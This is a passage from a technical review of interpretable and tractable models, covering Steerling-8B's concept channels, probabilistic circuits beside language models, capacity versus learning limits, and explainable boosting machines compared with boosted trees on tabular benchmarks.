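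Guide Labs describes the sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but their budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of roughly 50. The largest budget for models without concepts was $10^{20}$, while Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$. The curve fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast so far outside the fitted range, though perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted.

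Guide Labs also found that the concept channels improved with scale. Larger runs detected the labeled concepts more accurately, kept the known and unknown channels more separate, relied less on the residual, and gave concepts directions that better matched their names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. More parameters mainly improved detection and separation, while more training text mainly improved the match with the names. A formula that treats the two factors separately explained 62% to 94% of the variance between models, compared with 49% to 75% for one based on compute alone, though it also has five adjustable numbers instead of three.

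This is some evidence against the view that larger models must be harder to read, but it concerns only the concept channels. In the one large run, Steerling-8B, the known and unknown channels also became much more entangled during the last third of the main training stage, which the small tests had not predicted. A final stage with different losses reversed only part of this increase.

### Benchmarks against other models

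On seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, released by other organizations between 2023 and 2025, averaged 57.8%, and the best of them, OLMo 2, scored 67.3%. Guide Labs emphasizes that these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B.

Steerling-8B beat two of the six, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of its mathematics score. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, it scored 44%, while LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B scored 13% and 17%. On the five benchmarks without mathematics, it averaged 61.8% and the other two averaged about 64%. The concept channels contributed little to the high mathematics score. Steerling-8B scored only 14% on GSM8K before a final stage of training that included much more mathematics and code.

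Differences in training data can therefore outweigh the effect of the concept channels. The comparison does show that a model with these channels can be roughly as capable as ordinary models from a few years earlier. To measure how much the channels reduce capability, Guide Labs would need to train an 8-billion-parameter model without them on the same data.

### How much of Steerling-8B a person can read

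The concept channels explain only the last step. The 32 layers that compute the concept scores are an ordinary opaque Transformer, and they contain most of the model's parameters. If someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, Steerling-8B's explanation lists concepts such as "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". It doesn't show how the model got from the question to those concepts, or whether its reasoning was sound. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable. It also offers scores for how much each word of the prompt affected the answer, but these don't show the steps in between either.

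Most of the labeled concepts are topics, which limits what they can explain even at the last step. A concept's effect on a token is its score times the fixed factor $K_i \cdot W_y$. When the model has to complete "7 × 8 =", a "multiplication" concept can raise the scores of numbers in general, but it gives "56" the same advantage or disadvantage over "54" as it would after "6 × 9 =". The right answer has to come from information leaked into other labeled concepts, the unknown channel or the residual.

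In the finished model, the known and unknown channels together account for 87.6% of the size of the token scores, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. In the worked example, the share from the two channels is $(2.8 + 1.6)/5.0 = 88\%$. It would still be 88% if the known concepts contributed 0.4 and the unknown ones 4.0, so this share doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from labeled concepts.

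The unlabeled channel could carry a lot of information. At each position, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. There are about $2^{1412}$ ways to choose 128 concepts from 101,196, so the choice could convey about 1,400 bits even without the scores, whereas about 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the vocabulary.

A small residual can also change which token ranks first when scores are close. In the example, "risk" scores 4.4 from the concepts and 0.6 from the residual. If another token scored 4.5 and 0.3, it would rank higher on the concepts alone, but "risk" would have the higher total, 5.0 to 4.8.

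When Guide Labs removed the residual from a smaller model, all predictions had to pass through concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%. Steerling-8B therefore keeps the residual, whereas the design that Ismail and colleagues had described in December 2025 sent only the known and unknown concepts to the output layer.

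Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B from outside the company. They measured how the hidden state responds to small changes in the input, and how much of that response lies in directions that also change the labeled concept scores. About 500 of the labeled concepts covered nearly all of the response. They take this as evidence that predictions depend on the labeled concepts, but note that 500 is too many for a person to inspect. When they kept only 16, the predictions got worse.

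However, the test provides little evidence about whether the labels are right, because the concept scores are calculated from the hidden state. Enough different scores calculated this way would cover all of the hidden state's responses, whatever the scores were called.

Changing a concept and seeing how the text changes is a better test of whether its name is accurate. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden states and asked a language model to rate how strongly the concept appeared in the output, from 0 to 2. For 72 random concepts, the rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07 in an early version of Steerling-8B. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a rating of 0.91 but produced much better writing, which scored 1.59 out of 2 for quality, compared with 0.97 when the direction was added. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. After training that rewarded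 the model for responding to these changes, the ratings rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Many of the names therefore describe what their directions cause, partly because Guide Labs trained the model to make them do so.

### Whether the trade-off is an artifact of design

Barbiero and colleagues go further than Guide Labs and argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artifact of how people design models. They start from three conditions that make a model interpretable to a particular person. The model's concepts must change in the same direction as the person's, so that an apple the person considers rounder gets a higher roundness score. The prediction may change only when a concept changes. And the model must combine the concepts in a way the person can follow, such as a weighted sum.

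These conditions alone can cost accuracy, as the inequalities about information show. To recover it, Barbiero and colleagues add an opaque residual $r$ to the readable model $F$:

$$f(x) = F(c(x)) + r(x).$$

They train the readable part $F$ as if the residual $r$ did not exist, and train $r$ only to correct what $F$ gets wrong. Training them separately matters because a residual trained jointly with $F$ may learn the easy patterns first and leave $F$ little to learn. They also want the readable model and the full model to be consistent. If setting "round" to zero lowers the readable model's score for "apple" by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by 0.5 too.

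They compared five small language models with 4 to 10 million parameters. The training text, based on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories, had 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The model that used concepts alone had a perplexity more than ten times that of the ordinary network, or over 3.3 extra bits per token. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the model with an isolated residual came closest to the ordinary network. Changing a concept also affected that model's predictions about twice as much as it did in a model with an unrestricted residual.

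But with the residual switched off, the best model was about as bad as the one that used concepts alone, so its accuracy came mostly from the opaque part. An opaque correction can bring a readable model up to a network's accuracy, so the combined accuracy doesn't show that a model can be readable without losing accuracy. The design does offer a readable part that people can separate cleanly from the rest, and concepts that still influence the output. The trade-off remains in how much of the prediction the readable part can make on its own. A choice of more than 623 concepts might raise that share, but the stories were also unusually simple.

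OpenAI's weight-sparse Transformers, from November 2025, instead make the opaque part easier to follow. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. A layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others normally has a million weights, but it has only 10,000 if each unit keeps ten connections. Researchers can then trace the small set of connections behind a simple behavior. However, a sparser network of the same size predicts text less well. Barbiero and colleagues point out that sparsity limits how a model computes but not what its parts mean. Researchers still have to work out what each unit represents after training, so Wentworth's objection about labels applies.

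### Tractable circuits beside a language model

Tractable models can also help a network without being readable. Suppose a language model must use the word "umbrella" within the next ten tokens. It can easily compute how likely each token is to come next, but not how likely "umbrella" is to appear later. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would require adding up the probabilities of $10^{50}$ possible ten-token continuations.

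An HMM can compute this probability exactly, by tracking whether the word has appeared yet along with each latent state. One then multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{rule}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{network}}(\text{next token}) \times p_{\text{HMM}}(\text{rule holds} \mid \text{next token}).$$

If the network gives "took" 60% and "left" 40%, and the HMM puts the chance of a later "umbrella" at 10% after "took" and 30% after "left", the products are 0.06 and 0.12, so "left" now has a probability of two thirds. At the last position the HMM's probability is either 0 or 1, so the sentence satisfies the rule even if the HMM is a poor model of English, though it will be more awkward.

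Diffusion language models have a different problem that a circuit can solve. They generate text faster by filling in several tokens at once, but they choose each one independently. In *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example "He is from", followed by two blanks. Both "San Diego" and "New York" would fit, but independent choices can produce "San York". If the network gives "San" and "Diego" probabilities of 60% each and "New" and "York" 40% each, 48% of the results will be mismatched.

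A larger network wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the form of the output. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a full table of probabilities for just two tokens would need 10 billion entries. Li and colleagues instead multiply the network's independent probabilities by those of a circuit that has learned which tokens go together. Suppose the circuit gives 45% to each real city and 5% to each mismatch. After multiplying and rescaling, "San Diego" has a probability of 63%, "New York" has 28%, and the mismatches together have 9%.

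The rescaling requires a sum over every possible combination of tokens, which decomposability makes as cheap as a marginal probability.

On GSM8K, the circuit raised a diffusion model's accuracy from 34.0% to 56.4% when the model was limited to 64 steps per answer. With a second model, Dream, the gain was 10.8 percentage points. This task is much easier than modeling text alone, where circuits trail Transformers, because the network processes the context and the circuit only has to make the new tokens fit together. Training the circuit took about three GPU-hours, less than 2% of what reinforcement learning methods needed for similar gains.

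## Whether capacity or learning sets the limit

Circuits that model text on their own perform far worse than Transformers. The cause could be their form or the way people train them, and two papers from 2026 try to separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues changed one part of a model at a time to see how much each change hurt performance, while Shao and Liu measured how much of its capacity a trained circuit uses.

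### Averaging distributions and adding scores

Zhao and colleagues describe both kinds of model as next-token predictors. Each condenses the tokens so far into a short list of numbers and turns that list into probabilities for the next token. A circuit represents whole passages, but it can also predict the next token because it gives exact conditional probabilities.

The models differ in the last step. A circuit's list holds the probabilities of its latent states. Each state has a fixed distribution over the vocabulary, and the circuit predicts the next token by averaging these distributions, weighted by the state probabilities. A Transformer's list can hold any numbers, which the model combines into a score for each token. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

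Suppose the vocabulary is "tea", "coffee" and "milk", and the list has two numbers. A circuit might have one state that gives the words probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another that gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. "Milk" gets 10% whatever the context. Other distributions could favor "milk", but only by lowering the highest probability that "tea" or "coffee" can reach. A Transformer with the list $(a, b)$ could give the words scores of $a$, $b$ and $-a-b$. The list $(5, 0)$ then gives "tea" 99.3%, $(0, 5)$ gives "coffee" the same, and $(-5, -5)$ gives "milk" more than 99.99%.

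The average of the states' probabilities for a token can exceed one half only if at least one state gives that token more than half. Each state can do this for only one token, so a circuit with 128 states can give more than 50% to at most 128 different tokens, out of the 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary. This is a serious handicap for modeling text, where the context often nearly determines the next token.

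Transformers also have an output limit. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the list of numbers used to predict the next token is too short, the model must get the full distribution wrong in some contexts. But according to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), two numbers are enough to give the most likely token any probability, so a Transformer can still give that token a high one.

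### Swapping the output layers

To measure how much averaging reduces performance, Zhao and colleagues swapped the output methods of an HMM and a Transformer. Their "Logit-HMM" takes the logarithms of the state probabilities, computes a score for each token from them, and applies softmax. Their "Prob-Transformer" processes the context as usual and then averages fixed distributions. They compared these with an ordinary HMM and two-layer Transformer on three tasks: guessing the last letter of a word, predicting newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, and predicting Wikipedia text.

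Adding scores beat averaging on every task in both model families. On the Penn Treebank, the Logit-HMM did about as well as the Transformer. On the larger Wikipedia set, it did worse than the Transformer but better than the Prob-Transformer, so the output layer mattered more on that dataset than how the model processed the context. These results support the view that the form of circuits is too restrictive.

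The size of the effect is less certain. With 128 states, the Logit-HMM has 12.9 million parameters and the ordinary HMM 6.5 million, so a Logit-HMM with 64 states would be a fairer match. The models were also small, and adding states loosens the limit on confident predictions. Zhao and colleagues trained the HMMs with AdamW, a version of Adam, and every EM method had beaten Adam in the earlier tests on image patches, so some of the ordinary HMM's deficit could come from training.

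With the new output layer, the Logit-HMM can predict the next token but can't compute the exact probability that "umbrella" will appear within ten tokens. Computing such probabilities is the main reason to use an HMM beside a language model. The calculation relies on moving a sum over future tokens inside the output function, which works for a weighted average but not for softmax.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* tests the opposite change. It keeps the HMM's averaged output but has a Transformer read the context and set the probabilities of the states. After "they fired the coach after just one", an ordinary HMM predicts almost the same next words as it would if "coach" were "employee". The hybrid makes "season" and "game" more likely when the word is "coach". Its next-token perplexity was 60% lower, or about 1.3 bits, but its perplexity over whole continuations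 was only 10–15% lower, or about 0.2 bits per token.

An HMM has to infer its current state from the earlier words using the same tables it uses to generate text, whereas the Transformer can use any function of those words. Much of the HMM's loss on the next token therefore comes from this inference. The hybrid can still compute exact answers to queries about later words, because only the part that predicts those words has to be tractable.

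### Separation rank and the fixed variable tree

Zhao and colleagues measure how richly a model can combine two groups of variables, $A$ and $B$, by its separation rank. This is the smallest number $R$ of products that add up to the model's function:

$$f(x_A, x_B) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(x_A)\,h_r(x_B).$$

If $f$ is a probability distribution and $R = 1$, the two groups are independent. The clinic's distribution over fever and cough has rank 2, with one product for patients with flu and one for those without. If $B$ is always a copy of $A$ and there are 512 possible tokens, the rank is 512.

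A high rank makes strong dependence possible but does not guarantee it, because a table whose variables are almost independent can still have full rank. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, prove that a function's rank limits how far it can be from a single product, but give no general minimum distance.

In a structured-decomposable circuit, a fixed variable tree, with one variable at each leaf, determines how the product nodes may split the variables. If the tree for four tokens joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 before joining the pairs, no product node can combine tokens 1 and 3 alone.

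Zhao and colleagues' first theorem is that every such circuit has some division of its $T$ variables, aligned with the tree, for which

$$\log(\text{separation rank}) = \tilde{O}(T \log d).$$

Here $d$ is the largest number of independent functions that any subtree passes upward, and $\tilde{O}$ ignores smaller logarithmic factors. For a Transformer whose hidden vectors have $d$ entries, they cite a bound of $\tilde{O}(d \log d)$, which is similar to the circuit's bound if $T$ and $d$ are about equal. They conclude that a circuit can match a Transformer's separation rank along divisions that suit the circuit's tree.

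However, their proof only shows that the circuit's rank is at most this high. To show that circuits match Transformers, they would also need to prove that the rank can get this high. Cohen and Shashua prove such a lower bound for a related circuit, whose tree merges four image patches at a time. With 1,024 patches and 64 features at each node, separating the odd-numbered patches from the even-numbered ones gives a rank of at least $64^{256}$ for almost every choice of weights. Separating the first half from the second gives a rank of at most 64, because the halves connect only at the top of the tree.

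The comparison also leaves out most large Transformers, because the cited bound applies only to networks with fewer than $\log_3 d$ layers. According to *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020), rank starts to grow differently at that threshold. For a list of 4,096 numbers, as in Steerling-8B, the threshold is between seven and eight layers, and Steerling-8B has 32 layers.

### Copying with the right tree and the wrong one

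To test the effect of the tree, Zhao and colleagues generated passages in which half the tokens were random and the other half were copies. In one dataset, each copy came immediately after its original. In the other, the second half of the passage repeated the first. They trained the same balanced circuit with two orders of leaves, one that paired neighbors and one that paired each token with its distant copy. The average losses, in nats per token, were:

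| Data | Tree pairs neighbors | Tree pairs distant tokens | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

These numbers fit passages of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 512. After the first token, there are 15 random tokens to predict, at a cost of $\ln 512 \approx 6.238$ nats each, and 16 copies, which cost nothing if the model recognizes them. The best possible average is

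$$\frac{15 \times 6.238 + 16 \times 0}{31} = 3.018.$$

The Transformer therefore copied perfectly, and the circuits with the wrong tree did slightly worse than uniform guessing. (Zhao and colleagues describe the loss for distant copies as covering only the second half, where perfect copying would score zero, but the score of 3.018 suggests that they averaged over the whole passage.)

With the wrong tree, no training method could have succeeded. In both mismatched cases, the top split separates all 16 copies from their originals, so the circuit would need $512^{16}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, latent states at that split. This strongly supports the view that the circuit's form sets the limit, at least for data with this pattern. With the right tree, 512 states for each pair are enough, and training found a good solution. If all the remaining error falls on the copies, the circuit gave the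 correct token a probability of about 76%.

### How much fixed routing costs on real text

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a fixed tree does badly on English, which has no single pattern of copying. They let each position in a Transformer attend only to positions that the tree allowed. On the Penn Treebank, the loss rose from 3.818 nats for an ordinary Transformer to 3.827 with a tree for neighboring tokens and 3.871 with one for distant tokens. Perplexity rose by about 1% and 5% respectively, and the smaller increase is close to the variation between runs.

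Zhao and colleagues interpret the experiment as evidence that fixed routing hurts performance in any type of model, but on real text the effect was small. On their mixture of copying patterns, the neighbor tree raised the loss from 3.077 to 3.312, but the scores for that tree varied by 0.461, which is more than the increase, so this result isn't clear evidence either.

A Transformer with fixed routing is still much more flexible than a circuit. It can vary how much weight each permitted position gets, and it passes long lists of numbers through the tree instead of one choice among $h$ states. The result therefore suggests that the fixed tree is not the main reason circuits do badly on the Penn Treebank. The small amount of information that can pass through each split may matter more. The passages were short, though, and fixed routing might hurt performance more over thousands of tokens.

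### Mixing circuits with different trees

A circuit can use more than one tree by combining several circuits with different trees under a single sum node. The result is decomposable, so it still gives exact marginals, but it is no longer structured-decomposable. Zhao and colleagues' second theorem states that using multiple trees can greatly reduce the circuit size needed to represent some functions.

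Their proof uses a switch $s$ that selects one of two functions:

$$F(y, s) = \begin{cases} A(y) & \text{if } s = 1,\\ B(y) & \text{if } s = 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have a small circuit, but no single tree gives small circuits for both. A sum node can join the two small circuits, so $F$ has a small decomposable circuit. If $F$ also had a small structured-decomposable one, fixing the switch at 1 and then at 0 would produce small circuits for $A$ and $B$ with the same tree, which contradicts the assumption.

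The proof assumes that such a pair exists without giving an example. Its conclusion still holds, because de Colnet and Mengel had already proved an exponential gap between the two classes, as had earlier work on logic circuits cited in *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018). The two copying patterns are not such a pair. Tokens 1, 2, 17 and 18 copy only one another under both patterns, and so do tokens 3, 4, 19 and 20. A tree that first joins these groups of four needs only about $512^2$, or 262,000, states at a split, however long the passage is.

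In practice, mixing trees helped much less than the theorem might suggest:

| Data | Best single tree | Mixture of trained circuits | Mixture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copying patterns | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| Air-travel questions | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

The two mixtures in each row have the same form and size, so they can represent the same distributions. On the copying data, starting from separately trained circuits lowered the loss by 0.69 nats, and this difference comes entirely from learning.

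Even a loss of 5.431 is far above what the form can reach. An equal mixture of the two well-matched circuits from the earlier copying test would give every passage at least half the probability that the better circuit gives it. Compared with using the better circuit for each passage, this raises the loss by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per passage, or about 0.02 per token, so the mixture's loss would be about 3.2 if Zhao and colleagues measured it the same way in both tests. The circuits in the mixing test must have been much weaker than the earlier ones, since either of the earlier circuits alone would have averaged about 4.7 over the two patterns.

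The failure on the Penn Treebank is harder to interpret. Each component had only eight channels, equivalent to eight latent states, so any two parts separated by a split could share at most 3 bits of information. The loss of 6.527 corresponds to a perplexity of about 680 on a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so the model probably captures little beyond the frequency of each word. A better tree may not help until much more information can pass through it. The circuits for air-travel questions had four channels and were trained for only three passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues regard training these more general circuits as an open problem.

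### What trained circuits leave unused

Shao and Liu used far larger circuits and EM training. They trained hidden Chow-Liu trees on 16-by-16 patches of ImageNet photographs with anemone, the update rule that limits changes to the distribution. The circuits all shared the same tree and had between 16 and 2,048 states per hidden variable.

Each hidden variable below the top of the tree separates the values beneath it from the rest of the patch. Shao and Liu measured how much information the two sides share at all 563 such divisions. For each trained circuit, they drew at least 50,000 samples and averaged

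$$\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the values on the two sides. A circuit computes all three probabilities exactly, so the only error comes from sampling. The same measurement would be very hard for most networks.

With 2,048 states, the two sides of a division could share up to $\log_2 2{,}048 = 11$ bits. They shared 3.62 bits on average, and no division reached half its limit. Each doubling of the states raised the limit by 1 bit but the average by only 0.23, so the average was about half the limit at 16 states and a third at 2,048.

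Shao and Liu tested whether the circuits share so little information because photographs contain little dependence to learn. They trained networks to match the two sides of real patches. A network receives one side and 4,096 candidates for the other, only one of which is correct. The better it picks out the correct one, the more information the sides must share. The sides shared at least 8.37 bits on average, and the estimate exceeded what the circuits had learned at every division and size.

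The photographs contain more dependence than the circuits learned, and the circuits appear able to represent more. Shao and Liu therefore investigated whether parameter learning causes the shortfall. If the gain stayed at 0.23 bits per doubling of states, reaching 8.37 bits would take more than 3 billion states, so adding states cannot realistically close the gap without some change in the circuits' form or training.

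HMMs on text show a similar pattern. In the experiments with Transformers that read the context, an HMM with 16,384 states (a limit of 14 bits) and sparse tables did not predict significantly better than one with 1,024 states (10 bits) and full tables. The two needed similar amounts of computation. The sparse tables may have restricted the larger model, but the extra states alone didn't help much.

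### Why the gap is not all a failure of learning

The estimate for photographs is a lower bound, and the true amount could be much higher. Even a network that always picked the correct candidate from 4,096 would score only $\log_2 4{,}096 = 12$ bits, and the estimates for the larger blocks are close to this. At those divisions, the data contain more than the 11 bits that the circuit can carry, so capacity is also too small.

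A better matching test could raise the estimate, but not indefinitely. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a lower bound above about $2 \ln N + 5$ nats for arbitrary data from $N$ samples, so a large bound requires a huge number of samples. For 50,000 images, the limit is 38 bits. The two sides of a photograph could share hundreds of bits, and no such test could confirm it from that many images.

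The 11-bit limit can also be out of reach for a perfectly trained circuit. Shao and Liu show that if a hidden variable $Z$ separates blocks $X$ and $Y$, then

$$I(X;Y) = \underbrace{H(Z)}_{\text{use of states}} - \underbrace{H(Z \mid X,Y)}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\big[I(X;Z \mid Y) + I(Y;Z \mid X)\big]}_{\text{information about one block only}}.$$

In the clinic, flu is the hidden variable and $H(Z)$ is 0.72 bits. About 0.28 bits are lost because the symptoms leave some doubt about flu, and 0.35 because one symptom reveals something about flu that the other doesn't. Fever and cough share the remaining 0.10 bits. The circuit models the clinic exactly but uses only a tenth of the 1 bit that two states allow. Photographs may likewise need several bits of hidden state for every bit the two sides share. If so, 2,048 states could be too few to capture even 8.37 bits.

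The training records suggest that the circuit uses most of its states. Shao and Liu followed one hidden variable with 256 states through the first 800 updates. At the end of that period, patches were spread over the equivalent of 220 equally common states, or 7.8 bits, and a typical patch left only about 1.2 bits of uncertainty about its state. The state and the patch therefore shared roughly 6.6 bits. But circuits of this size shared only about 3 bits between the two sides on average, so more than half of the state's information probably concerned one side alone. This comparison is rough because it sets one variable early in training against an average at the end. If it holds, the states carry details of a block that don't help predict the rest of the patch. This may be a failure of training, or the circuit may need those details to model the block itself.

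### How much better starting points help

The failure is certainly due to learning in one case, when the latent states start out identical. As in the clinic example, these states always receive the same update, so they stay identical and the two sides share no information. A circuit with a million such states would predict no better than one with a single state. Shao and Liu prove this for any number of states and for EM, anemone and gradient methods such as Adam, including with small random batches.

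On a real computer, rounding errors eventually break the tie. With 1,024 states, circuits that started with equal weights finished only 5.3 nats per patch (out of about 2,460) behind circuits that started with random ones. So although the theorem explains why states need to start out different, exact ties don't explain the shortfall in practice.

Using early measurements to choose both the tree and the starting values improved the final score by 8.7 to 11.6 nats per patch, depending on the number of states. At 1,024 states, the gain was 11.6 nats, which is about 0.02 bits per color value, or half a percent of the total. Doubling the states from 512 to 1,024 gained slightly more, 12.7 nats. Starting values from a neural teacher didn't help more. With anemone, one ordinary random start beat them at five of the seven sizes.

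These gains show that the usual starting points miss better solutions, but not that much better ones exist. They only weakly support the view that learning is the main limit, because several quite different starting methods led to similar results. The circuits may be near the best that their form allows, or all the methods may stop at similar solutions that fall short of that limit.

### An experiment with a known answer

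Researchers could separate the two explanations by generating data from a circuit whose parameters they know, then training a new circuit of the same form and size on that data. The new circuit can match the original, so any shortfall must come from learning or from too little data. They could rule out too little data by generating more.

Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2019) ran small tests of this kind in *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*. In one, eight hidden causes switched on patterns of pixels in 8-by-8 images. They trained models with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 hidden variables, each from 500 random starts, and counted how many true causes each model found. Models with eight hidden variables often missed some causes, although they could represent all eight. Larger models found more, and their spare variables were mostly unused or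 near-copies of others.

In the larger models, which variable matched which true cause kept changing until fairly late in training, so they did not succeed just because one of their many variables happened to start near each cause. Extra capacity can therefore make learning easier even when the data don't require it. When a larger circuit does better in an experiment, the smaller one may already have had enough capacity.

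Zhao and colleagues' copying test resembles an experiment of this kind, since the right tree with enough states can represent the data exactly. By the estimate above, the circuit learned about 8.6 of the 9 bits that each token shares with its copy, more than twice the average that Shao and Liu measured on photographs. Ordinary training can therefore find strong dependence when each state has one clear role. This counts against a general inability to learn and suggests that the lower average on photographs comes from either the model's form or the messier structure of photographs.

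A more decisive version would use a circuit with 2,048 states and the same tree as Shao and Liu's, in which the two sides of most divisions share about 8 bits through many weak, overlapping patterns. If new circuits trained with anemone on data from this circuit again captured only about 3.6 bits, learning would be the limit even when the form suits the data perfectly. If they captured nearly all 8, the form would probably be the cause of the shortfall on photographs.

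Researchers could also show directly that learning sets the limit for photographs by finding parameters for an existing circuit that predict much better than any that training has found. A failed search would prove little, since better parameters might still exist. To show that capacity sets the limit, someone would have to prove that no parameters would let a circuit do much better on photographs, and the known lower bounds cover only artificial distributions.

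## How far structured models fall short on tables, text and images

Researchers can measure the shortfall without knowing what causes it. On tables, they compare how well interpretable models and black-box models predict a single outcome. On text and images, they compare the likelihood scores of probabilistic circuits and deep networks. The results range from a near tie to a gap of thousands of bits per image.

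### Additive models and boosted trees

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is usually among the most accurate readable models for tables. It is an additive model with a curve for each column and terms for selected pairs of columns. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns one column at a time. For example, it fits a small tree to the current errors using only age, adds the result to the age curve, and moves on to the next column. It cycles through the columns many times. The finished curves are lookup tables, so a prediction is a sum of table entries.

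Researchers usually compare it with XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs that build ensembles of boosted trees. The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. For hospital readmission, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who returned to the hospital than to a random patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

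*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, July 2026) compared six methods on 24 real and 16 synthetic tables. One method, RuleFit, extracts rules from a tree ensemble and takes a weighted sum of the useful ones. Krishnamoorthy's method, IAIML, adds up short patterns such as "over 75, with more than two admissions" and has two versions, R and A.

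| Model | AUC, all 40 | AUC, 24 real | AUC, 16 synthetic | Average parts, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 0.8980 | 0.9151 | 120 |

EBM leads overall only because of the synthetic tables, which Krishnamoorthy built to contain particular kinds of interaction. On the real tables, LightGBM leads by 0.0014 in AUC, which means it would rank about 14 more of every 10,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case correctly. Scores varied far more from table to table, with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

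The last column counts leaves for the boosted trees, lookup-table cells for EBM, and rules, patterns or other terms for the rest. By this count, EBM is no smaller than the boosted trees, but it is easier to read. All of its cells for age form one curve, which a doctor can read at a glance, while boosted trees spread the effect of age over many leaves. The models that are both short and readable have fewer than 150 parts and lose about 0.01 of AUC on the real tables.

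### When a restricted form helps

IAIML looks for pairs of columns that are informative only together. It sorts each column's values into four groups and scores each pair by

$$I(x_i, x_j; y) - I(x_i; y) - I(x_j; y),$$

where $y$ is the outcome. For the staircase lamp, the two switches together provide 1 bit about the light and each alone provides none, so the score is 1. A table with 100 columns has only 4,950 pairs, so the program can check them all.

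One synthetic table had two interacting pairs of columns among its 100. IAIML-A scored 0.960 and EBM 0.956, while XGBoost scored 0.881 and LightGBM 0.870. Boosted trees could represent these interactions, but they choose tests greedily and so easily miss them, as they do with parity. The additive form helped because it matched the data.

That advantage disappears when three columns interact. On a synthetic table based on the parity of groups of three columns, all six methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. Allowing longer patterns to capture such interactions can make predictions worse on other tables. When Krishnamoorthy let a version of IAIML-R use three conditions per pattern instead of two, its average AUC over the 40 tables fell from 0.907 to 0.849. The program could express more models with the longer patterns, but it selected worse ones from the larger set.

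### A larger gap after heavy tuning

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found a clearer disadvantage for EBM in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables that did not represent a real prediction task. For most models, they tried 200 random settings besides the default, then combined the best into an ensemble.

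They ranked the models by Elo, the rating system from chess. A model with a lead of $\Delta$ points should beat its rival on a share

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of the contests. LightGBM reached 1532 and EBM 1292, so LightGBM should win about 80% of the time. RealMLP, a neural network, led with 1569.

A model can win by a tiny margin, so Erickson and colleagues also measured improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's error. It averaged 6.4% for RealMLP, 8.3% for LightGBM and 14.4% for EBM. EBM loses most comparisons, but usually by a small margin. For example, if the best model on some table has an AUC of 0.900, which counts as an error of 0.100, then at these averages LightGBM would score about 0.891 and EBM about 0.883.

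Tuning probably explains part of why TabArena found a larger gap between LightGBM and EBM than Krishnamoorthy, who found a near tie. With default settings, LightGBM and EBM scored almost the same in TabArena, at 1206 and 1202. Tuning and ensembling raised LightGBM by 326 points and EBM by only 90. Krishnamoorthy's search for LightGBM settings took an average of eight seconds per training split, so the settings it found may have been far from the best. TabArena also includes tables with numerical outcomes and tables with more than two classes, both of which Krishnamoorthy left out.

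*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables, in 68,500 runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This is consistent with the TabArena averages, because a readable model can do worse on average and still match the best model on many individual tables.

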